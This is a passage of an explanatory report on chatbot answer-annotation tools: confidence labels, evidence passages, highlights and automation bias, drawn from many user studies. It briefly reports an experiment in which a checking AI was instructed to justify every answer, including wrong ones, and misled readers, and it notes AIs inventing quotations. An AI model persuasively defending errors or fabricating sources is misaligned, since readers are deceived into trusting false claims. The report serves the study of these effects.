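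The experiments also didn't vary who supplied the marks. Users might take a warning more seriously if it came from an independent organisation, or dismiss it if they had never heard of its source.

The favourable results still suggest that an external annotator should mark complete claims or figures instead of scattered words, limit the number of warnings, and offer a quick way to check each one. A developer could test such a tool by giving people real chatbot answers with a realistic share of errors, with and without the tool's actual marks. People would first answer alone, as in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, so that the developer could measure how much good advice they followed and how much bad advice they resisted.

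## What do people think a confidence label means?

A label such as "85% confident" can mislead even when the number is sound, because readers may not interpret it as the tool's maker intended. Warren, Eser and colleagues used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study how people interpret such labels in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, at the time of the research. All the participants were in the United States and already used AI.

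### Four readings of "85% confident"

In March 2025, the researchers interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 for an hour each and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. Some versions rated confidence in the answer as high or low, some gave it as 85% or 30%, and some expressed it in the wording of the answer.

All eight young people interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading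 is, but the differences matter because each reading calls for a different amount of checking.

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 statements about a new medicine, and a tool marks the whole answer "85% confident":

| What the patient thinks 85% means | What the patient concludes | What the patient has reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% risk of an error | The statements that could do harm, such as the dose |
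| The share of the answer that is right | Three of the 20 statements are wrong | Every statement, until the three errors turn up |
| The share that matches the source | 17 statements match the cited leaflet | Whether the leaflet is current, and the other three statements |
| Proof that the AI has checked | The answer is safe to use | Nothing |

The tool's maker may mean something else. If the software asks the question several times, 85% could be the share of new answers that agree with the one on the screen. It could also be the chance that each statement in the answer is right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 statements in an answer are right would then be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

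Scores can also affect people's confidence in their own judgement. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a score for the whole answer didn't significantly change people's confidence in the AI. But it lowered their average confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5, and scores on reasoning steps lowered it to 3.96. People may have taken the scores as a sign that the question was hard, or doubted an answer they had just adopted from the AI.

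### What people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and reading what other people had said about the topic.

The two least common methods were asking the AI for a confidence level and comparing several chatbots, both of which many annotation tools automate. Still, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when an AI isn't confident about health, 77% about legal matters and 59% about everyday questions. The survey didn't cover why these methods were less common, but respondents may not have known that they could ask the AI for its confidence, or may have doubted that its reply would be worth much.

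How often people say they check AI answers depends heavily on the question they are asked. In a survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of respondents chose factual content when asked "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?" In a survey by Warren and colleagues, only 1.4% said they always verified answers. The first question prompts people to name something they always check, which probably explains part of the gap.

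*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined chat logs with 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. Users tended to do both more often when the answer was hedged, with a slight tilt towards questions such as "Are you sure?" over outright disagreement. The true rate of checking could be well above 28.7%, because the logs don't record web searches or clicks on sources, the methods that people in the survey used most.

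People's checking habits may limit what any label can do. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people's general tendency to check had the strongest influence on whether they checked an answer. People who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A label may therefore be more useful for helping people who already check decide what to check than for persuading others to start.

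### An experiment with 5,151 people

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The conversation was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block in a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water daily, and the wrong starting dose was 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

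The researchers compared six displays:

- the answer alone
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

People rated the answer's accuracy, how much information they had to judge it, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression, each on a five-point scale. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked about trust and overall impression again.

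Among people who saw some sign of confidence, the average ratings of accuracy were:

| Answers compared | Perceived accuracy (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Actually right | 3.77 |
| Actually wrong | 3.62 |

The confidence signal changed the ratings by 0.15 points, about as much as the answer's correctness did. The signal's effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so there is no sign that it helped people tell them apart.

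The labels could have helped only by making people read more carefully, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness. A wrong dose was as likely to be labeled "high confidence" as the right one. The result therefore shows how much an arbitrary label sways people, but it is little evidence of how useful an accurate one would be. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* describes an experiment that varied the accuracy of the confidence scores shown to 184 people solving logic puzzles with AI advice. Well-calibrated scores improved their decisions by 20%, compared with 2% for badly calibrated ones.

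The type of display also made little difference. Before people knew whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with high/low labels or source icons than with percentages. Yet most interviewees had preferred percentages, which they found more exact. No display made people trust the chatbot significantly more than the answer alone did.

Once the researchers revealed the correct answer, the differences between displays disappeared. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the AI's answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. This is at most a minor weakness of labels, since people mainly need them before they know the truth.

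Trust fell most when a wrong answer had been labeled high confidence. One interviewee had predicted this reaction: "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may therefore be preferable. But the extra loss was small, and part of it probably arose because the high-confidence label had raised trust beforehand, so trust had further to fall. A tool that understated confidence to be safe would also encourage people to reject correct answers.

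*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of lasting harm because it measured people's choices over many rounds. For each of 50 questions about capital cities, people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up later, then learned whether they had chosen well. For one group of 25 people, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 questions. This group's scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the AI's wording had by then become a reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

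The experiment by Warren and colleagues couldn't reveal such effects because each person saw only one screenshot. Participants couldn't click on a source or on the "Learn more" link beside the label, and they didn't have to act on the answer. Someone who rates a wrong dose 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy might still look it up before taking the drug. The researchers also argue that confidence signals had weaker effects on medical answers, which people trusted less in general. But they found no significant difference between topics in how high and low confidence affected perceived accuracy.

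### What people assume when there is no label

People tend to read a plain statement as a confident one. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginning of an AI's answers to questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when its answer began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it contained no sign of confidence. When the AI expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

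This may partly reflect what people expect of machines. In experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched a person and a machine decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. People judged the machine to be more confident, even though the two were equally accurate and equally fast. The difference also appeared with general knowledge questions, but it was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions.

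An annotator that marks only doubtful statements should therefore also show which statements it couldn't check.

### Words or percentages?

People attach different numbers to words such as "likely", even though these words look easier to understand than percentages. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. In studies cited by *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), interpretations of "possible" range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe, so "possible error" may sound more probable beside a drug dose than beside a film's release date.

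Language models often assign higher probabilities to these words than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions and compared the results with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison that put "likely" at 80% for chatbots and 65% for people. If an annotator lets a judge model choose the word, the reader may infer a lower probability than the model's.

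A percentage avoids this problem, but the interviews show that people can still disagree about what it measures. It may also convey a model's uncertainty less well than words do. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. The same percentage can also mean different things for different questions. Models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. An unadjusted 85% would then be too high for a hard question and possibly too low for an easy one.

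Numbers aren't always more informative than words. In *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, people's verbal statements of confidence separated their right and wrong choices more reliably than their percentages did. This finding is about how well people express confidence, but a confidence label's usefulness also depends on how readers interpret it.

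Using both words and numbers could help. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, argue that numerical translations should help people interpret the words more consistently. One format they tested puts the range directly after the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". The order may matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people said which outcomes a phrase fitted. With "unlikely [20% chance]", they tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range, much as they did with "unlikely" alone. With "20% chance [unlikely]", their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one. If the same holds for AI answers, an annotator that uses both should put the number first.

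### What to write on a label

Makers should know what their confidence values mean before they decide how to present them, according to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), which also recommends familiar concepts and suggestions that people can act on. For an annotator, the meaning depends on how the software reached its verdict. These invented labels for the treaty date show the difference:

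| Where the mark comes from | Vague label | Clearer label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten repeated answers | 70% confident | 7 of 10 repeated answers gave 1951. They may share a mistake. |
| The chatbot's own estimate | 90% confident | The chatbot rated its own answer 90%. This tool did not check the date. |
| A second AI without web search | Verified | A second AI also gave 1951. It did not look at a source. |
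| A search that found nothing | Low confidence | No source found for this date. It may still be right. |

A tool's maker should describe a score as the chance that a statement is right only after testing the score. The label could then read "In our tests, 80 of 100 statements with this mark were right" and link to the questions and chatbots used in the tests.

Labeling each claim separately would also rule out one of the four interpretations. Readers can take an 85% label on a long answer to mean that 85% of the answer is correct, but they can't interpret a label on a single date that way, because the date is either right or wrong.

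The interviewees wanted to know how the software produced its scores, but an explanation may not change how much people rely on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The groups were about equally confident in their decisions, at 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7, and reported similar reliance on the AI. These are group averages, so a clear label might still correct a specific mistake, such as the belief that the AI has already checked its answer.

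## Does showing the evidence work better than showing a score?

Even a clearly worded label only gives the reader a verdict to accept or ignore. If a tool marks a treaty date of 1951 as "35%", the reader learns that the year may be wrong but not what the right year is. A sentence from an official record dating the treaty to 1952 would show both, so evidence seems better than a score for a claim like this. The experiments partly support that view, but the benefit depends on what the evidence shows and how long it takes to read.

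### Checking has to be cheaper than searching

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of an AI's advice improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. Its main example is a maze. If the AI says only that there is a way through, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check within seconds whether the path crosses a wall.

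Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in each of those tests, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 showed that explanations produced such a gain. Most of those explanations listed what had influenced the AI, such as the words that made a review look fake, which doesn't establish whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld sorted the tests after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

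They name factual questions answered from a trusted source as a rare case in which a highlighted piece of text is enough to verify an answer. Even then, the passage has to save effort. Suppose it takes *c* seconds to read the passage and *s* seconds to find the answer without it. If the passage fails to settle the question in a share *f* of cases, the user has to search anyway:

average time with the passage = *c* + *f* × *s*

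Showing the passage saves time only if the average time to check a claim by reading it first is less than *s*, the time needed to search without it. For the treaty, reading might take 10 seconds and searching 60. If one passage in ten doesn't settle the claim and the user has to search anyway, the average is 16 seconds. For a claim that sums up a long report, the passage might take 40 seconds to understand and fail to settle the claim half the time. The average would then be 70 seconds, so ignoring the passage would be faster.

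The maze also shows why it is easier to confirm a true statement than to reject a false one. A valid path proves that there is a way through, but after finding a faulty path, you still don't know whether another one works. Similarly, one good passage can confirm a claim, but an irrelevant passage doesn't rule out better evidence elsewhere.

### Highlights on the page

The browser extension *PageGuide* answers questions about web pages and highlights the text or parts of images that support its answers. In a laboratory experiment, 92 students each judged eight AI results, half with the highlights and half without, and had up to three minutes for each.

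| | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Time without highlights | Time with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 65% | 77% | 73 s | 67 s |
| Right answers | 71% | 86% | 82 s | 71 s |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 70% | 76 s | 77 s |

Highlights helped students judge both right and wrong answers more accurately but saved time only on the right ones, as the maze example would suggest. The time saving is less certain than the gain in accuracy because the published averages are inconsistent. Without highlights, the average times for right answers and for wrong answers are both longer than the average for all answers.

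Half the tasks concerned information on a single long page. On these, students who had the whole page open could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy was 53%, when guessing would have given about 50%. Highlights raised accuracy modestly, to 62%.

In the other tasks, where the AI had moved through several web pages, accuracy rose from 76% to 88%. The plain version of these tasks left out both the highlights and the screenshots of each step, and some students complained that they could see only the AI's final output. Part of this gain therefore came from having any evidence at all.

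In a separate test on the single-page tasks, 70% of the evidence the extension picked matched what human annotators had chosen, and it found 60% of their evidence. *PageGuide* also highlights evidence for answers it wrote itself, whereas an external annotator would have the harder job of finding evidence for a statement that another company's chatbot may have made from memory.

### Highlights that made errors harder to catch

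An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a much less favourable result. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested Highlighted Chain of Thought, which makes a model mark the key facts in a question and mark them again where it uses them in its answer. The reader sees matching colours in both places.

The researchers asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with a two-minute limit per answer. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them.

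| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72% | 55% |
| Average time | 62 s | 47 s |

The highlights made students faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. This may be because the colours show where a number came from but not whether the model used it properly. Suppose a question asks for the cost of 12 pens at £3 each, and the model adds the numbers to get £15. The "12" and "£3" in the answer would still match their colours in the question, even though the model should have multiplied them.

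Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On their figures, this holds if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But if 10% were wrong, students with highlights would judge about 82% of answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer unread would score 90%. The highlights made students worse at catching wrong answers, which is the main reason people check answers.

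### The full document, three passages or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of help. They showed 162 people in the United States a set of details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer. The third saw an AI-written explanation.

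| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Accuracy on all answers | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the answering AI (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The figures for right and wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy, the average acceptance rate and the 30% share of errors. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the number of errors they caught differed greatly. Those who read the AI's explanation missed most of the wrong answers. They also trusted the answering AI more, although they trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

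The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had instructed this second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors would probably have helped more. The result is still relevant to second-AI checkers, because a checker that shares the first model's mistake may also defend it persuasively.

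People who saw the passages also rejected more right answers. Suppose 100 answers include 10 wrong ones and people judge them as they did in the experiment. With the passages, they would accept about two wrong answers and reject 14 right ones. With the AI explanation, they would accept six wrong answers and reject two right ones. The passages are the better choice for a drug dose, where a missed error can do serious harm, but perhaps not for a film's release date.

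Short passages may also leave out what a reader needs to judge a summary. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. People with the full article also did somewhat better than those with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

### When explanations help

An AI's explanation can improve decisions if people can test its reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with LSAT logic questions, which contain everything needed to answer them. It also compared explanations with scores:

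| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| The AI's answer and its probabilities | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so only people with the language model's explanations did better. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The probabilities gave no benefit, perhaps because they didn't help people work out the answer.

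Explanations are less useful when readers can't judge the argument. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. When shown only the answer, people accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation that argued for the answer raised these shares to 75% and about 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

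Only the two-sided explanation clearly improved both rates. But each version had only 25 participants, and those who saw the two-sided explanation were 60% accurate overall, no better than those who saw the model's full reasoning. Two-sided explanations are a promising format for tools that use a second AI to check answers, but the evidence for them is still limited.

### A link is not the same as a passage

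Many chatbots already link to sources, but users still have to do most of the checking. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how 308 people used such links. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Each AI answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

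| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone improved both rates, while explanations made people agree more in general. Even with links alone, people got only about 53% of the questions right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study answered wrongly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

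A major reason for the limited benefit is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The people who clicked may already have been more careful. Most of them still gave the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate. They had to find the right part of the page and understand it, and a short passage could save them that work.

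Some participants took links alone as a sign of reliability. An annotator that adds a source icon without showing the relevant text could have the same effect.

The explanations sometimes contained evidence against the answer. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but its explanation gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. Still, a tool could help by placing the conflicting statements side by side, so that readers could see the problem without opening another page.

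### More detail can get in the way

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a complete map of claims and evidence helps users more than a source passage does. In the study, 26 researchers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. The tool splits the AI's answers and the papers into separate claims, matches them, and shows which of the answer's claims have support and which relevant claims the answer left out. The comparison version only showed the source text when a user clicked on a sentence.

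With *PaperTrail*, the researchers' trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they kept about as much of the AI's draft as before. They also found the tool harder to use, and some complained of clutter. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the tool typically took 90 seconds to process a new question. One participant admitted relying on the AI more because time was short, so a faster tool might have done better. The experiment also measured how many words people changed but not whether they corrected errors, so people may have made better edits without making more of them.

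A simpler display drew attention to suspicious quotations. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI that quoted from research documents. Software compared each quotation with the original text and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the relevant place. In the comparison version, the quotations had no colours and users could open only the document as a whole.

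With the colours, people hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times, up from 3.5. This overstates the increase in checking, because nearly 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were on the coloured underlines, which the other version didn't have. People opened sources an average of 2.6 times, up from 1.8. That difference could be due to chance, but they made significantly more visits of under 30 seconds. Trust also rose, from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught more errors.

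The marks were unusually precise. Of 1,340 quotations, the software marked 84 yellow or red, and a manual review found that 79 of these were wrong, including 37 that the AI had invented. The researchers didn't review the green quotations, so the share of wrong quotations that the software caught is unknown. Matching a quotation is also much easier than checking a paraphrase, because the software only has to compare words. A green underline means the quotation closely matches the document's wording, but the quotation may still contain small changes, be out of context or fail to support the point.

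### Passages or summaries?

A short verbatim passage beside the claim is the best choice when a sentence or two can settle it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with passages caught about twice as many errors as people with AI explanations, and they worked faster than people with the full article. The passage should include enough surrounding text to show any conditions and should link to its exact place in the document. If an AI selects the passage, ordinary software should confirm that the words appear in the source.

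Scores can still help users decide which passages to read. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who used both kinds of citation mark hovered over each yellow or red underline 3.2 times on average, compared with 0.9 times for each green one. They used the colour to decide where to look and the source to judge the quotation. None of these experiments compared showing a passage with showing a percentage for the same claims, so the size of the passage's advantage over a score alone is unknown.

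When the evidence is spread over many pages, it is harder to avoid having another AI summarize it. The summary should give the case for and against the statement, with a quotation for each point that the reader can check. A summary that only defends the answer is the riskiest display here, because it saves the most time and leaves the most errors undetected.

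## Can a checking tool make people less careful?

A coloured mark can show users which passages to read, but it can also lead them to stop reading the rest. Whether they catch more or fewer errors depends on how much they checked before they had the tool.

An annotation tool exposes users to both kinds of automation bias error. They can reject a true statement because the tool wrongly flagged it, or trust a false one because the tool didn't flag it.

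### When flags replace a user's own checks

Suppose a set of AI answers contains 100 claims, 10 of them false. A tool has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, close to the best result that Obeso and colleagues got from their probes. It sorts the claims like this:

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 81 | 84 |

Before they had the tool, users checked some of the claims at random. Now they check only the flagged ones. If a check always reveals whether a claim is true, the results are:

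| Claims checked before | Errors found before | Claims checked with the tool | Errors found with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 70 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| 80 | 8 | 16 | 7 |

With the tool, someone who used to check 40 claims finds three more errors with less than half the work, while someone who used to check 80 saves a lot of time but finds one error fewer. Under these assumptions, the tool helps people find more errors only if its detection rate exceeds the share of claims they used to check. The false alarm rate affects how much work the flags create, but not this comparison. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, hedging words had a detection rate of about 25%. At that rate, anyone who used to check more than a quarter of the claims would find fewer errors.

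Real users don't choose which claims to check at random. Someone who knows the subject might find six of the ten errors by checking the 40 most suspicious claims. The tool would then have to catch more than 60% of the errors, rather than 40%, to improve on that person's own checking. The count also treats all errors as equally serious, but a tool that catches seven misspelt names and misses three wrong doses would be a poor substitute for a careful reader.

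The loss comes entirely from the change in behaviour. If the person who used to check 80 claims checked the 16 flagged ones and a random 28 of the others, they would find eight errors on average, as many as before, with only 44 checks. If they still made 80 checks, including the 16 flagged claims, they would find about nine.

### Accepting a wrong flag

A user can also reject whatever the tool flags without checking it. In the example, this user avoids seven false claims but rejects nine true ones and still believes three false ones, which makes 12 mistakes. Someone who believed all 100 claims would make only 10. At these rates, rejecting every flagged claim reduces mistakes only if more than one claim in eight is false. Rejecting flagged claims may still be sensible for drug doses, where believing a false claim does more harm than doubting a true one.

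An experiment with an early version of ChatGPT showed what wrong flags can do. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, tested 2,159 people in the United States. Participants saw 40 political headlines and said whether they believed them or, in other groups, whether they would share them. Some saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline. Its verdicts were:

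| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT detected 90% of the false headlines, yet its checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. The only significant changes in belief were harmful. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines for which its answer was uncertain rose by 9 points. Some readers may have taken the uncertainty as a sign that the story could well be true.

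Human-written fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly because readers believed more of the true ones. But these checks gave a clear and correct verdict every time, so the comparison reflects their accuracy and clarity as well as their source. The researchers also collected the human-check group's answers a year later.

In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 judged the headlines from its training data. The true headlines were more recent, which may be why it so often gave uncertain answers about them. Many chatbots can now search for recent news. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warning labels reduced trust in false posts whether the label named AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform as its source. Labels attributed to AI worked slightly better than some of the others. This suggests that people respond to correct warnings, but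 it doesn't remove the concern about true statements that a tool flags by mistake.

### Trusting text because it has no flag

When some items carry warnings, people may find those without warnings more believable. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Explaining the labels to users may not prevent it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The wider evidence on warnings is mixed. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes studies in which warnings on individual items had no effect and others in which they backfired.

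A large experiment on images shows how a label can affect items that don't carry it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, each with a claim and an image. Some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels on the AI images. For one group, the researchers deliberately put a third of the labels in the wrong place. Compared with people who saw no labels, the two groups that saw them responded like this:

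| Post | Change in belief when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | Lower |
| True claim with an AI image | Lower |
| False claim with a human-made image | Higher |
| True claim with a human-made image | No significant change |

People appear to have used the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true, even though the label described only how the image was made. Overall, people who saw labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but the effects were small. For example, people judged false claims with AI images correctly 85% of the time when the image had a label and 82% when it didn't.

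Annotation tools can also lead readers to assume that unmarked text is true. For example, a citation checker may leave a sentence unmarked because its link works. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) highlights faulty arguments on web pages but doesn't check whether the text is true. A participant in a study of the tool pointed out that the highlights could make people assume the rest of the text was fine.

Users can reasonably trust unmarked text somewhat more. In the example with 100 claims, 10% of all claims are false, but only 3.6% of the unflagged ones are. But users are mistaken if they treat 3.6% as zero or extend the same trust to statements the tool never examined.

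### Do people check less when they have help?

In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw marks on reasoning steps opened fewer links and searched the web less. Most other evidence comes from tools that don't annotate a chatbot's answer.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) cites research in which people made both errors of automation bias in aviation and monitoring tasks. It also cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they started using it. If annotators have a similar effect, their users could become worse at noticing errors the annotators miss.

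The report's main example of automation bias is an experiment with 2,784 people. It found that people were less likely to correct an AI's errors if correcting them took more effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), gives a less worrying picture. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the source table on the same screen. Half only had to say whether each figure was right. The others also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one.

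The extra step led people to reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy didn't fall (68% with the extra step and 66% without it). A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers knew the attitudes of fewer than half of the participants, and the differences don't prove that attitudes caused the errors.

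Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without them. It does suggest that small amounts of extra effort matter, so users will probably dispute fewer claims if an annotator makes them fill in a form to dispute a claim but lets them accept it by doing nothing. In the experiment, the type of error mattered much more than the extra step. People caught 82% of the figures with altered digits but 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

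A similar weakness appeared in an experiment with a fact-checking browser extension. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people an article about films and the data behind it. The extension had an automatic checker based on GPT-4.1, an AI chat, a table and a tool for making charts. The researchers had planted six claims in the article and could compare 79 verdicts on them with their own:

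| Researchers' verdict | Checker agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Impossible to verify from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 71% | 76% |

Both totals look fairly good because most of the verdicts were on true claims. The checker recognised only 41% of the misleading claims, and the participants 52%. Most of the mistakes were on one claim, that dramas had the highest average rating and so audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The rating was correct but the conclusion was faulty, and a checker that confirms the number can easily miss that.

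The similar pattern of mistakes could mean that participants followed the checker, but they might have made the same mistakes alone, and the study had no group without the checker for comparison. Most participants did not accept its verdicts passively. After using the checker, they often made a chart to see whether it was right, and one person stopped using it after it gave a wrong verdict. Ordinary readers might check less, because the participants were comfortable with data and knew that the researchers were studying how they checked claims.

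Telling users that a person has checked AI material can have mixed effects. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university. A teaching assistant checked and corrected AI-made podcasts, question lists and study guides, then released them as "AI-generated and academically verified". Of the 36 students who gave feedback, one said that after seeing the label, "I relaxed and actually learned". Another said, "The verification made me more critical, not less", because deeper questions replaced questions about accuracy.

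Relaxing was reasonable for these students, since a person they knew had checked everything. Relaxing at an annotator's green mark would be riskier if the tool missed three errors in ten. Dang and Nguyen also warn that a label can remain in use after the checking becomes less careful, for example when the amount of AI material grows faster than the time available to review it. Students who had access to the materials did better in the exam than the researchers' comparison predicted, but no group received the same materials without the label, so the study can't show what effect the label had.

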